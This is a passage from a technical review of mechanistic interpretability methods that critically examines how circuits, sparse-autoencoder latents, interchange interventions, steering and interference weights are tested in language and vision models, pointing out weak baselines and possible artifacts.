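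A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. A core limited to edges shared by all bands recovered as little as 14 percent in the largest model. Requiring perfect consistency therefore removes connections that the task needs, probably because several connections can serve the same function and each extraction keeps different ones.

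This is fairly good evidence that the circuits carry out one computation, but heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, and Li and Subramani's results show that circuits made of them can be hard to tell apart even across tasks. Makou and colleagues used a positive control to check for this problem. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and found that their tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss the difference between two computations that used different latents within the same components. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal representations between bands and found no difference, though such a match can be trivial if the alignment method is flexible enough.

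The evaluation method can also hide differences between the circuits. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, instead of only the selected edges. In the Pythia models, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 points.

Circuit differences sometimes accompany differences in behavior. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, split addition in Gemma 2 2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand. For each subtask, Sun ranked all the model's edges by the effect of ablating them, then compared the rankings. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families, and problems with a longer first number fell into a different family from those with a longer second number. Swapping the operands also changed accuracy by more than 20 points in some cases. Sun infers that the model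 hasn't fully learned that operand order doesn't matter.

The number of families depends heavily on the threshold, since at 0.4 all the subtasks belong to a single family. As Makou and colleagues point out, Sun didn't test whether the structural differences were functional. Running one family's circuit on another family's problems would show whether the difference in circuits explains the difference in accuracy.

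### Attribution graphs on different prompts

Birardi and Paulo compared attribution graphs for 97 entities in four domains: US state capitals, book authors, company founders and painters. Average overlap between the sets of latents ranged from 0.29 for paintings to 0.47 for states, above chance in every domain. These figures probably measure overlap between graphs for different entities, although Birardi and Paulo present them as stability across rephrasings of a prompt about the same entity. They report 1,225, 210, 91 and 66 pairs, which are exactly the numbers that 50, 21, 14 and 12 entities can form, and those entity counts add up to 97. If so, the results are closer to evidence of reuse across a task than of stability under paraphrase.

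On that reading, the overlap is expected, because a prompt about Dallas and one about Oakland share the words "capital", "state" and "containing", and latents for those words should appear in both graphs. For states, overlap fell from 0.54 in early layers to 0.29 in late ones, where the model has to produce a particular answer.

The shared latents also show that a label can be too specific. Birardi and Paulo label latents automatically from their activity on a few short test prompts. Fifteen latents had the label "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph. Birardi and Paulo count this as an appropriate reassignment, but a latent involved in both answers more likely helps produce state capitals in general, which someone who saw only the Dallas graph would have missed.

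Their interventions also show which causal effects are specific to the labeled latents. They suppressed the latents labeled for one entity and amplified those for another, then did the same with random latents from the same layers. In three of the four domains, the random latents removed the original answer more often than the labeled ones did. For books, they removed it in 88 percent of pairs, compared with 64 percent for the labeled latents. But the random latents rarely produced the intended new answer. For US states at the default settings, the labeled latents produced it in 31 percent of pairs and the random ones in 5 percent. Tuning the strength and the choice of latents for each pair raised the labeled figure to 73 percent. Enough disruption of any kind can remove an answer, so its removal by ablation is weak evidence about what the ablated latents represent.

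Palit and colleagues traced graphs back from a probe's score instead of from the next token, to find what makes a concept readable inside the model. They used 100 prompts each for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. The latents that best predicted the probe's score appeared in 6 to 21 times as many graphs as a random latent did. They describe these latents as a core shared by circuits that otherwise vary.

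A random latent is an easy baseline to beat, because most latents in a large dictionary are rarely active. If a typical latent appeared in 4 percent of the graphs, any latent that appeared in a quarter of them would be about six times as common, whatever it represented. A stricter control would use latents that are as common as the tested latent on other kinds of text.

The latent most informative about sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to mark the kind of text rather than its sentiment. A latent for reasoning responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", wording that was common in the reasoning prompts. It appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and none of the simple recall prompts, but the two sets differ in wording as well as in reasoning. Testing reasoning prompts without such comparisons, and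 recall prompts with them, would separate the effects of wording and reasoning.

### Stability across pruning settings

An edge can also be stable in the sense that it survives different analysis choices. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, takes the attribution graph for one prompt, prunes it with B different combinations of thresholds, and gives each edge e the score

s(e) = (number of settings in which e survives) / B

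Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. With nine settings, the consensus was about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that survived in at least one setting, and it kept about 81 percent of the graph's total edge weight in Gemma 2 2B. The settings must not be nested, because if every looser setting kept all the edges of the stricter ones, the consensus would be the strictest circuit. Parekh avoids this by combining strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and vice versa.

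Reuse averages over prompts with the settings fixed, while s(e) averages over settings with the prompt fixed. The two can disagree completely:

| Edge | Survives all settings on one prompt | Recurs across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, but tied to one phrase in the prompt | yes | no |
| Weak, but part of every prompt's computation | no | yes, at a loose setting |

Pruning removes weak edges, so strong ones survive. In a larger grid of 25 settings, edges that survived in every setting had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived in only one. A high s(e) therefore makes it less likely that an edge is an artifact of the analyst's choice of threshold, but it gives no reason to expect the edge to appear on another prompt.

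Parekh tested whether the consensus matters causally. Across 20 prompts, patching the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer moved the output toward that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched on influence. Patching all the nodes from every setting moved it by 34.2. The gap between the consensus nodes and the influence-matched nodes suggests that influence alone doesn't explain the effect, at least on short factual prompts.

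### Do the effects of latents add up?

A latent's causal effect could also depend on which other latents are active. If removing the "China" latent lowers the score of "Beijing" by 2 when a "capital city" latent is present and by nothing when it is absent, no single number describes the effect of "China". Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how often this happens. For each prompt they take the 16 most active latents, remove random subsets of them, and record a behavior such as the model's preference for the right verb form. They then predict the behavior g from the set S of latents that remain:

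g(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the latents i in S

The additivity residual is the share of the variance in g that the best such sum leaves unexplained. Two latents are enough to show how it works:

| Latents kept | Effects add | Either one is enough | Each cancels the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |
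| Additivity residual | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

A low residual could mean that the rest of the network responds almost linearly, in which case any set of directions would give a low residual. Ma and colleagues therefore compared the latents with random rotations of them. Each rotation replaces the 16 latents' contributions with 16 mixtures that span the same subspace and have the same total, so only the way that total is divided changes.

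The SAE latents had a lower median residual than the rotations in all 18 combinations of three models and six behaviors. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the medians were 0.02 for the latents and 0.12 for the rotations. The subspace and the rest of the network were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the directions the SAE learned. This is evidence against the view that an SAE's latents divide a subspace arbitrarily.

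However, one dominant latent on each prompt could also give the SAE its advantage, even if latents rarely combined in simple ways. A behavior that depends on a single latent always has a residual of zero, because that latent is either present or absent and a sum can fit two values exactly. A rotation spreads the latent over many mixtures. Removing different numbers of these mixtures moves the activation through many intermediate values, where a nonlinear response produces a residual. Repeating the comparison after excluding the most influential latent would help to separate these explanations. The test also fits new effects θᵢ for every prompt, so it doesn't show that a latent has the same effect on different prompts.

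Adding up individual effects predicted the combined effect much less well for steering. Adding several directions at once moves the network further from its ordinary states than removing latents that are already active. Ma and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the response on 1,400 exam questions. The sum of individual effects left 64 percent of the variance unexplained, and including pairwise interactions still left 39 percent. So when researchers steer with a whole group of latents, as Deng and colleagues did with the components they found through co-activation, they can't infer each latent's contribution from the effect of steering with it alone.

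## Causal tests that artifacts can pass

Steering worked about as well on Levinson's random groups of latents as on most of the candidate simplices, so an intervention can succeed even when the interpretation behind it is wrong. The search for a place to intervene may be flexible enough to always find one. The intervention may also send a signal along a path the network doesn't normally use. Some connections between latents are only side effects of packing many of them into few dimensions.

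### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that it requires a mapping from the network's variables to the algorithm's under which matching interventions have matching effects. One of their examples is an algorithm that checks whether its first two inputs are equal and whether its last two are equal, then answers "yes" if the two checks agree.

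Here is a small network for the same task. Its inputs are zeros and ones, its hidden units are h₁ = |x₁ − x₂| and h₂ = |x₃ − x₄|, and it answers "yes" if h₁ = h₂. To test whether h₁ stores the result of the first check, a researcher uses an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction attached:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 1, 0, 0). Both hidden units are 0 and the answer is "yes".
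2. Run it on a source input, (1, 0, 0, 0). Now h₁ is 1.
3. Run the base input again with h₁ set to 1. The answer becomes "no".
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, replacing the base's first check with the source's. One check now finds equality and the other doesn't, so the algorithm also answers "no".

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. It is 100 percent here. If the researcher had wrongly matched the first check to h₂, the network and the algorithm would agree on only half of random pairs.

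Real networks rarely keep a variable in one neuron. If the two neurons held h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, patching either one would mix the two checks. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns the activation vector into new coordinates. In this example, φ only has to add and subtract. Researchers swap some of the new coordinates and then apply the inverse of φ. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation as φ until the patched outputs match the algorithm's, so the researcher fits φ to the same kind of agreement that later counts as evidence.

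### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a perfect match always exists if φ can be any reversible function. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activation vectors, at every layer.
- For every layer and every output, some activation vector leads to that output.
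- The network is large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

For any algorithm that solves the task, there is then a map φ with an IIA of 100 percent. Since each activation vector identifies its input, φ can compute the value of the algorithm's variable from that input and store it in a coordinate. After the swap, the inverse of φ can return an activation vector that leads to the required answer. The algorithm is mostly in φ, while the network only preserves the input and turns vectors into outputs. This resembles Newman's objection that any collection can be given any structure if the relation can be chosen freely.

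The experiments went beyond the theorem by showing that the maps also worked on networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as φ and reached an IIA of over 80 percent on a randomly initialized network for the equality task. They also tested indirect object identification, using an algorithm whose one variable records whether the sentence repeats the first or the second name. The maps reached 100 percent on randomly initialized Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. A high IIA with a flexible map is therefore not evidence that training produced the structure.

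But training doesn't always find the map that the theorem guarantees. One of the algorithms for the equality task copies the first input and computes everything else in the final step. Its IIA stayed around 50 percent with every kind of map, apparently because even the flexible maps were too small.

The maps worked on inputs they had not seen in training, which should not have happened if they had only memorized examples. Sutter and colleagues leave this open, but one of their experiments suggests part of the answer. IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. The maps had probably learned to handle particular names, which would carry over to new sentences with the same names. Testing the maps on new names is therefore a stronger check than testing them only on new sentences.

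The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. The largest Pythia model studied began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most flexible map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, while the linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. The linear score is thus better evidence of something the model learned. However, a linear map can miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma. They share the intuition that the linear result is more trustworthy but say they can't justify it formally.

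Geiger and colleagues suggest approaching such questions through generalization and prediction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out a related problem, which is that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every matching intervention does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction is a stricter definition that helps with this problem by also assigning each of the algorithm's variables its own block of the network's variables.

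### Dormant pathways

Linear methods can go wrong too, even when they patch only one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number x. Its hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so h₃ carries the signal. Here is what happens when a researcher patches from the input 5 into the input 1:

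| Patched direction | Hidden units afterward | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output, but patching their mixture works as well as patching h₃. The two inputs differ in h₁, and the patch spreads this difference over both units. This makes h₂ nonzero, which never happens in a normal run. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected, h₂ dormant, and the mixture's apparent success an interpretability illusion.

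A similar case occurs in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Distributed alignment search produced a direction in an MLP block, although earlier work had found that the block contributes little to the task. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole block, which includes the direction, slightly increased the preference. Removing the part of the direction that the block's output ignores lowered the reduction to 13.5 percent. Patching a direction in the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, reversing it on average, and by 127.5 percent after a similar removal.

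Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the evidence and the word "illusion". Patching directions in MLP blocks changed the predicted name in at most 4.2 percent of cases, and they regard this result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a smaller shift still matters, because several components can contribute to the same signal.

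Wu and colleagues also claim that the removal test rejects h₃, the direction that carries the signal in the toy network. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. This drop occurs only because the vector is shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the drop larger. Rescaling also gives 5 for the mixture of h₁ and h₂, because only one direction affects this network's single output. The test therefore can't distinguish h₃ from the mixture in the toy network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader doubt about the test. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden layer lets the mixture take over the role of h₃. The case for an illusion is stronger in GPT-2, where patching one direction in a block had an effect that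 patching the entire block didn't.

The reply's more general point is that inputs naturally cause variation in directions that later layers ignore. A good direction can therefore have a disconnected part, so finding such a part isn't enough to reject the direction.

A later version of the problem needs no disconnected direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tested a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Suppose a layer has a coordinate g for gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and a coordinate n that makes the verb plural when it is positive. For both words n is −1, so the network correctly uses singular verbs. Now take the linear map φ(g, n) = (g, n − g):

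1. "Man" becomes (−1, 0) and "woman" becomes (1, −2).
2. Patching the first coordinate from "woman" into "man" gives (1, 0). Reversing φ gives g = 1 and n = 1, so the verb becomes plural.
3. Patching in the other direction gives (−1, −2), which reverses to n = −3, so the verb is singular.

The results of both patches match the false rule, although the network never connects gender with verb number. In Pythia-1B, maps only slightly more flexible than rotations produced such a "parasite feature", which had strong effects on held-out sentences. Rotations were less effective, but the paper proves that they can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

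The same kind of map produced a more plausible result in Llama 3.1 8B. It seemed to find the variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition, and changing this variable changed the tens digit as expected. But when the researchers ablated the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, close to the 99.1 percent average for random pairs. Models can sometimes compensate for an ablated part, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use the supposed variable.

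The study also suggests a check that doesn't rely on ablation. For a real feature, each input should already lie in the region that produces its own answer. This was true of ordinary subject-verb agreement. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. Looking for unusual activations is less reliable, because the direction that makes verbs plural is in normal use on other sentences.

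### Interference weights

Even in an unaltered network, some connections between features serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study this in small networks that compress features into few dimensions and then recover them. Take the earlier example of four features in three dimensions, with each direction scaled to length 1. If the columns of W are these directions, the network's output is ReLU(WᵀWx), and the connections between features are the entries of WᵀW:

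| | China | Capital city | Music | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Capital city | −1/3 | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Music | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Cooking | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1 |

The task requires only the 1s on the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries are extra connections, equal to the cosines between different directions, which can't all be zero in three dimensions. When only China is present, ReLU removes the negative values these connections produce, so they have no effect. When China and capital city are both present at strength 1, the extra connections lower both outputs to 2/3. Such useless or harmful connections are called interference weights.

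Comparing inputs can't reveal interference weights, because a trained network's weights are the same for every input. Comparing training runs works better. In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights agreed between two seeds, while the interference weights were independent. After longer training, the interference weights became more structured but still didn't agree perfectly between seeds. In a more complicated toy model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not have separated the two.

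Researchers at Anthropic reduce the problem in larger models by weighting each connection by co-activation. If Vᵢⱼ is the fixed weight from latent i to a later latent j, and aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations, then the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is

TWERAᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where E is the average over many tokens. Suppose a "music" latent has a weight of 2 to a "Beijing" latent but is never active with it. Its TWERA is zero. If a "China" latent has a weight of only 0.5 but an activation of 4 whenever "Beijing" is active, its TWERA is 2.

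Because TWERA relies on co-activation, it has the same weaknesses. The latents for court names and Latin phrases were active together only because they shared a legal topic, but an accidental weight between them would still get a sizable TWERA. Conversely, if one latent suppresses another so reliably that they are never active together, their TWERA is zero even though the connection matters.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) test whether TWERA helps predict causal effects. Two latents both seemed to represent green, judging by the texts that activated them and the tokens they promoted. Inhibiting one changed a model's answer about the color of grass from green to red, while inhibiting the other did not change the answer. According to TWERA, the second latent mainly fed into latents for hexadecimal color codes. Consistent with this, inhibiting it changed the model's answer about the hex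 code for green to the code for blue.

The wider test used ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, one latent could change the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and its rankings were scored on a scale where 0 means the right latent always came first and random guessing averages 0.5. It scored 0.457 when given only activating texts, 0.381 when also given the main downstream latents, and 0.355 when given the promoted tokens as well. The improvement is modest, and ten groups are too few to measure it precisely.

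### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measure what a connection does more directly. They expanded a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs. A connection's effectiveness estimates how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities. For a connection of weight w from a source with activation s to an output token with probability p, it is

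effectiveness = ½ w² · E[s²p(1 − p)]

With s = 1, a weight of 3 on a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00045. A weight of 1 on a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 200 times as large.

Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when someone removes the connection, so a harmful connection has a negative value. If a connection adds 2 to the score of a token that has a probability of 1 percent, removing it raises the loss by about 2 when that token comes next and lowers it by about 0.009 when a different token does. The connection's helpfulness is therefore zero if that token comes next in about one of every 230 uses. Because the helpful cases can be this rare, measuring helpfulness takes a lot of data, and Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens for their random samples.

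The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection was harmful, and it was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking connections by effectiveness rather than strength moved up continuations such as the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE".

Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70 percent of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful. So high effectiveness shows that the network uses a connection, but only the very highest values also suggest that the connection is useful.

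The filtered model is still hard to read. In a random sample, 47.6 percent of connections had positive average helpfulness, which would leave more than 150 million in the full model. About 2.4 percent of connections would account for 90 percent of the benefit, but that is still about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would make the connections sparser.

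### Steering at different strengths

A latent's effect can also change with the strength of the intervention. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, recommend testing a grid of conditions. One axis is the steering strength, and the other is whether the researcher steers with one latent, several latents or a random direction. In Qwen3-1.7B, they examined a latent whose top-activating texts earned it the label "AI self-disclaimer". They steered with it while asking the model questions such as whether it was sentient:

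| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

When a disclaimer latent was strengthened to +500, disclaimers became rarer and the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. A latent that causes disclaimers should not have this effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label described the setting in which the latent is normally active, not what it causes. However, only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 passed their test for varied, nonrepetitive text, compared with 89 without steering, so part of the change may be due to damage to the model.

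They found a cleaner case in Gemma 2 2B. Suppressing a latent with a similar label raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6 to 100 percent, and the text remained as varied as usual. But 61.1 percent of the answers still contained a disclaimer, so in most of them the new voice didn't replace it. The label predicts the drop in disclaimers but fails to predict the "we". A search through Qwen's 50 top-ranked latents found no further coherent switch, so it isn't clear how common such changes are.

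Suppressing any one of three Qwen latents for philosophy, disclaimers and wonder left recipes and car instructions intact, but suppressing all three made the model write some texts in which meaningless codes replaced ingredients and other content. This happened in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that changed the activation vectors by a similar amount, and none of 360 when the researchers suppressed five other sets of three latents. Those five sets made the model break down into repetition more often than the original three did, so a comparison of overall damage would have pointed to the wrong latents.

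## Tests on vision models

A researcher can change one property of an image by a known amount, such as by turning a curve 10 degrees, and check whether the model's units respond as their labels imply. The best-known early tests of this kind used InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs.

### Curve detectors

One early layer of InceptionV1 has ten neurons that respond to curved lines, each at its own preferred orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how simpler curve detectors in the preceding layer feed into them in *Zoom In*. Each connection is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. An earlier detector excites later ones with a similar orientation, with the positive weights lying along the curve, and inhibits later ones with the opposite orientation.

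When the orientation changes, the grid of weights turns with it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write this symmetry as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where a and b are two detectors and T rotates both. If T is a quarter turn, the weights between two upward-facing curve detectors match those between two right-facing ones, except that the grid itself has also turned.

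A convolutional network such as InceptionV1 is built to use the same weights at every location, but nothing in its design ties the weights for one orientation to those for another, so the symmetry must come from training. The symmetry also supports the label. Many of the images that most excite one of the ten neurons show clocks, but if the neurons were a set of clock, wheel and plate detectors, we would not expect their weights to be rotated copies of one another.

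The weights are the same for every image, so the symmetry shows consistency across orientations and not across inputs. It is also hard to say how surprising the symmetry is, because the researchers chose the four detectors in their main example for clean weights and even spacing. A useful null control would measure the symmetry for all ten detectors and for random groups of ten neurons from the same layer.

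Experiments with images support the label more directly. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) rotated images that activate one neuron and found that as its activation faded, the neuron for the next orientation became active. Simple drawings of curves raised one neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for about 55 percent of that neuron's total activation, and some of the rest came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed while sorting. However, tiny changes to a drawn curve sometimes changed the response greatly.

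The ten neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the network and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps. This is better evidence for the family than another detector at a known orientation would be, because the symmetry predicts detectors at the missing orientations.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of an artificial network by hand, and its curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones do. Their algorithm is therefore enough to produce the behavior, though InceptionV1 also has many smaller weights whose role is unknown. Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies, and curve detectors formed there too. The rotated copies were built in, so only the appearance of a curve detector counts as a successful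 prediction.

None of the seven arguments for curve detectors in *Zoom In* measures how much the network's classifications depend on them, and Olah and colleagues call their evidence from other networks anecdotal. The role of inhibition needed separate tests. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* argues that inhibition is not simply the reverse of excitation, because ReLU treats positive and negative values differently, and supports this with experiments that disable inhibitory connections.

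### Interactions between image regions

Another approach looks for relations between parts of the input instead of between internal units. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, mask different parts of an input x and record the network's score v, usually the log-odds of the correct category. The interaction effect of a set S of parts is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(x_T), summed over all subsets T of S

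where x_T is the input with only the parts in T visible. Suppose a network recognizes motorbikes, and the two parts are a wheel and a headlight:

| Visible parts | Score v | Interaction effect of that set |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | −2 |
| Wheel | −1 | 1 |
| Headlight | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 2.5 |

The last effect is 2 − (−1) − (−1.5) + (−2) = 2.5. It is the part of the score that appears only when the input contains both the wheel and the headlight.

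The four effects add up to 2, the score for the full image. For each masked image, adding only the effects of sets without a masked part also gives the right score. This would be true of any four scores, including an untrained network's, because the formula only converts four numbers into four others. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists this exact match among the properties that make the explanation faithful, but it can't be evidence that a network learned anything.

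Li and Zhang recognize that I(S) might be a mere mathematical transformation, so they set four requirements for a real concept:

- On any one sample, only a few sets have large effects.
- The same sets recur on other samples from the category.
- Other networks trained on the same task have the same sets.
- A set pushes the score in the same direction on different samples.

The tests used networks on photographs, handwritten digits, 3D scans and tables of data. A typical sample had 20 to 80 salient sets, meaning sets whose effect was more than 5 percent of the strongest one. With a stricter threshold of 10 percent, a list of 30 to 100 common sets covered more than 60 to 80 percent of a sample's salient sets. Between 50 and 95 percent of one network's salient sets were also salient in another network, and this overlap was highest for the sets with the strongest effects. The overlap was usually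 below 5 percent for random sets.

The random sets are an easy baseline to beat. Ten parts can form 1,024 possible sets, but only 55 of those contain one or two parts. If each network had 50 salient sets and all of them were that small, the two networks would share at least 45, or 90 percent, regardless of what the sets meant. A general preference for certain units can look like agreement about a task, as with the MLP blocks in language-model circuits. Random sets of the same sizes as the salient ones would be a fairer control.

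For the fourth requirement, Li and Zhang measured how often a set's effect had its more common sign. The average, weighted by frequency, was usually above 0.8. The lowest possible value is 0.5, but a set that is salient on only three samples would average 0.75 even with random signs. The weighting reduces this problem by counting rare sets less, so the result is good evidence mainly for common sets.

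### When the requirements fail

Li and Zhang also looked for networks that fail the requirements. When they gave training samples random labels or added noise to the inputs, fewer salient sets recurred across samples and their signs became less consistent. The requirements can therefore reveal a difference that the exact match can't. But a network that memorizes wrong labels has still learned something and uses it, even though it lacks structure that applies to other samples.

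In another experiment, every bird was blue and every background red. The networks relied much less on interactions between image regions, presumably because color alone was enough. Color is a real feature of these networks in the sense that they learned it and use it, so the lack of interactions is not evidence against it.

Later work by the same group weakens the case for sparsity as evidence of concepts. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that salient sets must be few under three conditions. The network has no interactions among very many parts, its average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible, and its confidence doesn't collapse on masked inputs. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) writes the last condition as

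ū(k′) ≥ (k′/k)^p · ū(k)

where ū(k) is the average gain in score from showing k parts and k′ is at most k. With p = 2, for example, showing half as many parts must preserve at least a quarter of the gain. Sparsity then follows from smooth behavior on masked inputs and doesn't require sparse activity inside the network.

Analysts can also increase sparsity. Newer versions of the method divide each score between AND interactions, which need every part in a set, and OR interactions, which need at least one. Analysts choose the division that minimizes the total strength of all interactions, so the sparsity is partly a result of that search. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports interactions that are sparser and agree better between networks than the original ones, but its method is designed to find interactions that networks share.

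The comparison with untrained networks is more informative. Ren and colleagues found that networks with random weights mainly have interactions among a medium number of parts. One reason is that there are 252 ways to choose five parts out of ten, but only ten ways to choose one. Early training removes most of these interactions and leaves simple ones. Later training adds increasingly complex interactions, starting at about the time the gap between training and test loss begins to grow. These complex interactions generalize poorly, so a network can learn an interaction that isn't useful on new images.

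Even an interaction that meets all four requirements describes only how the output depends on the input, so the model may have no internal unit that represents the wheel and headlight together.

### Which latents different tasks use in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied internal directions instead. They trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2, a vision model from Meta trained on unlabeled images. Their SAE variant builds each direction from real activation vectors to make training runs agree better. DINOv2 divides an image into 256 patches and gives each one an activation vector.

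To find which latents a task uses, they scored each latent by multiplying its average activation by the dot product of its direction and the task's linear readout. Two latents can both score highly for a task without ever being active on the same patch, so sharing a task is a different relation from co-activation.

Classification, segmentation (outlining objects) and depth estimation mostly relied on different latents. The top 100 latents for each task also pointed in more similar directions than random latents from the dictionary, which Fel and colleagues take as a sign of specialized subspaces.

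The selection rule could produce much of this similarity. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.4 with the same readout and are otherwise random, the cosine between them averages 0.4², or 0.16. Two random directions in DINOv2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04. Classification has 1,000 readouts, one per category, which would also help explain why its latents are more spread out. The right control is to select latents the same way for random readouts.

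The whole dictionary also clusters more than evenly scattered random directions do, but that is a weak comparison. DINOv2's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an SAE needs more latents where there is more to reconstruct, which Fel and colleagues suggest could explain the clustering. Some dictionary directions are nearly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts, so a search for related latents that uses only high positive cosines would miss these pairs.

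Co-activation and directional similarity were only weakly correlated (0.28), so one explains about 8 percent of the variance in the other. Fel and colleagues suspect that even this weak correlation could come from the method. If you multiply co-activation by directional similarity for every pair of latents and add the results, you get the total squared length of the reconstructed vectors, which must be positive. This argument is only suggestive, because a positive total doesn't guarantee a positive correlation.

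### Latents that respond to edited images

Image edits give better evidence about what the latents respond to. Fel and colleagues masked random parts of the image 8,000 times per explanation and found that some of the most important latents for classifying rabbits, foxes and cats depend mainly on the animal, and their activity disappears without it. These latents are active almost everywhere except on the animal, so a heat map of their activity would wrongly suggest that they detect the background.

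They call these "Elsewhere" latents and interpret them as a learned form of negation, meaning that the object is in the image but not where the latent is active. The masking shows that the latents depend on the animal, but a latent for "the surroundings of a rabbit" would behave the same way, so the experiment doesn't establish that they represent negation.

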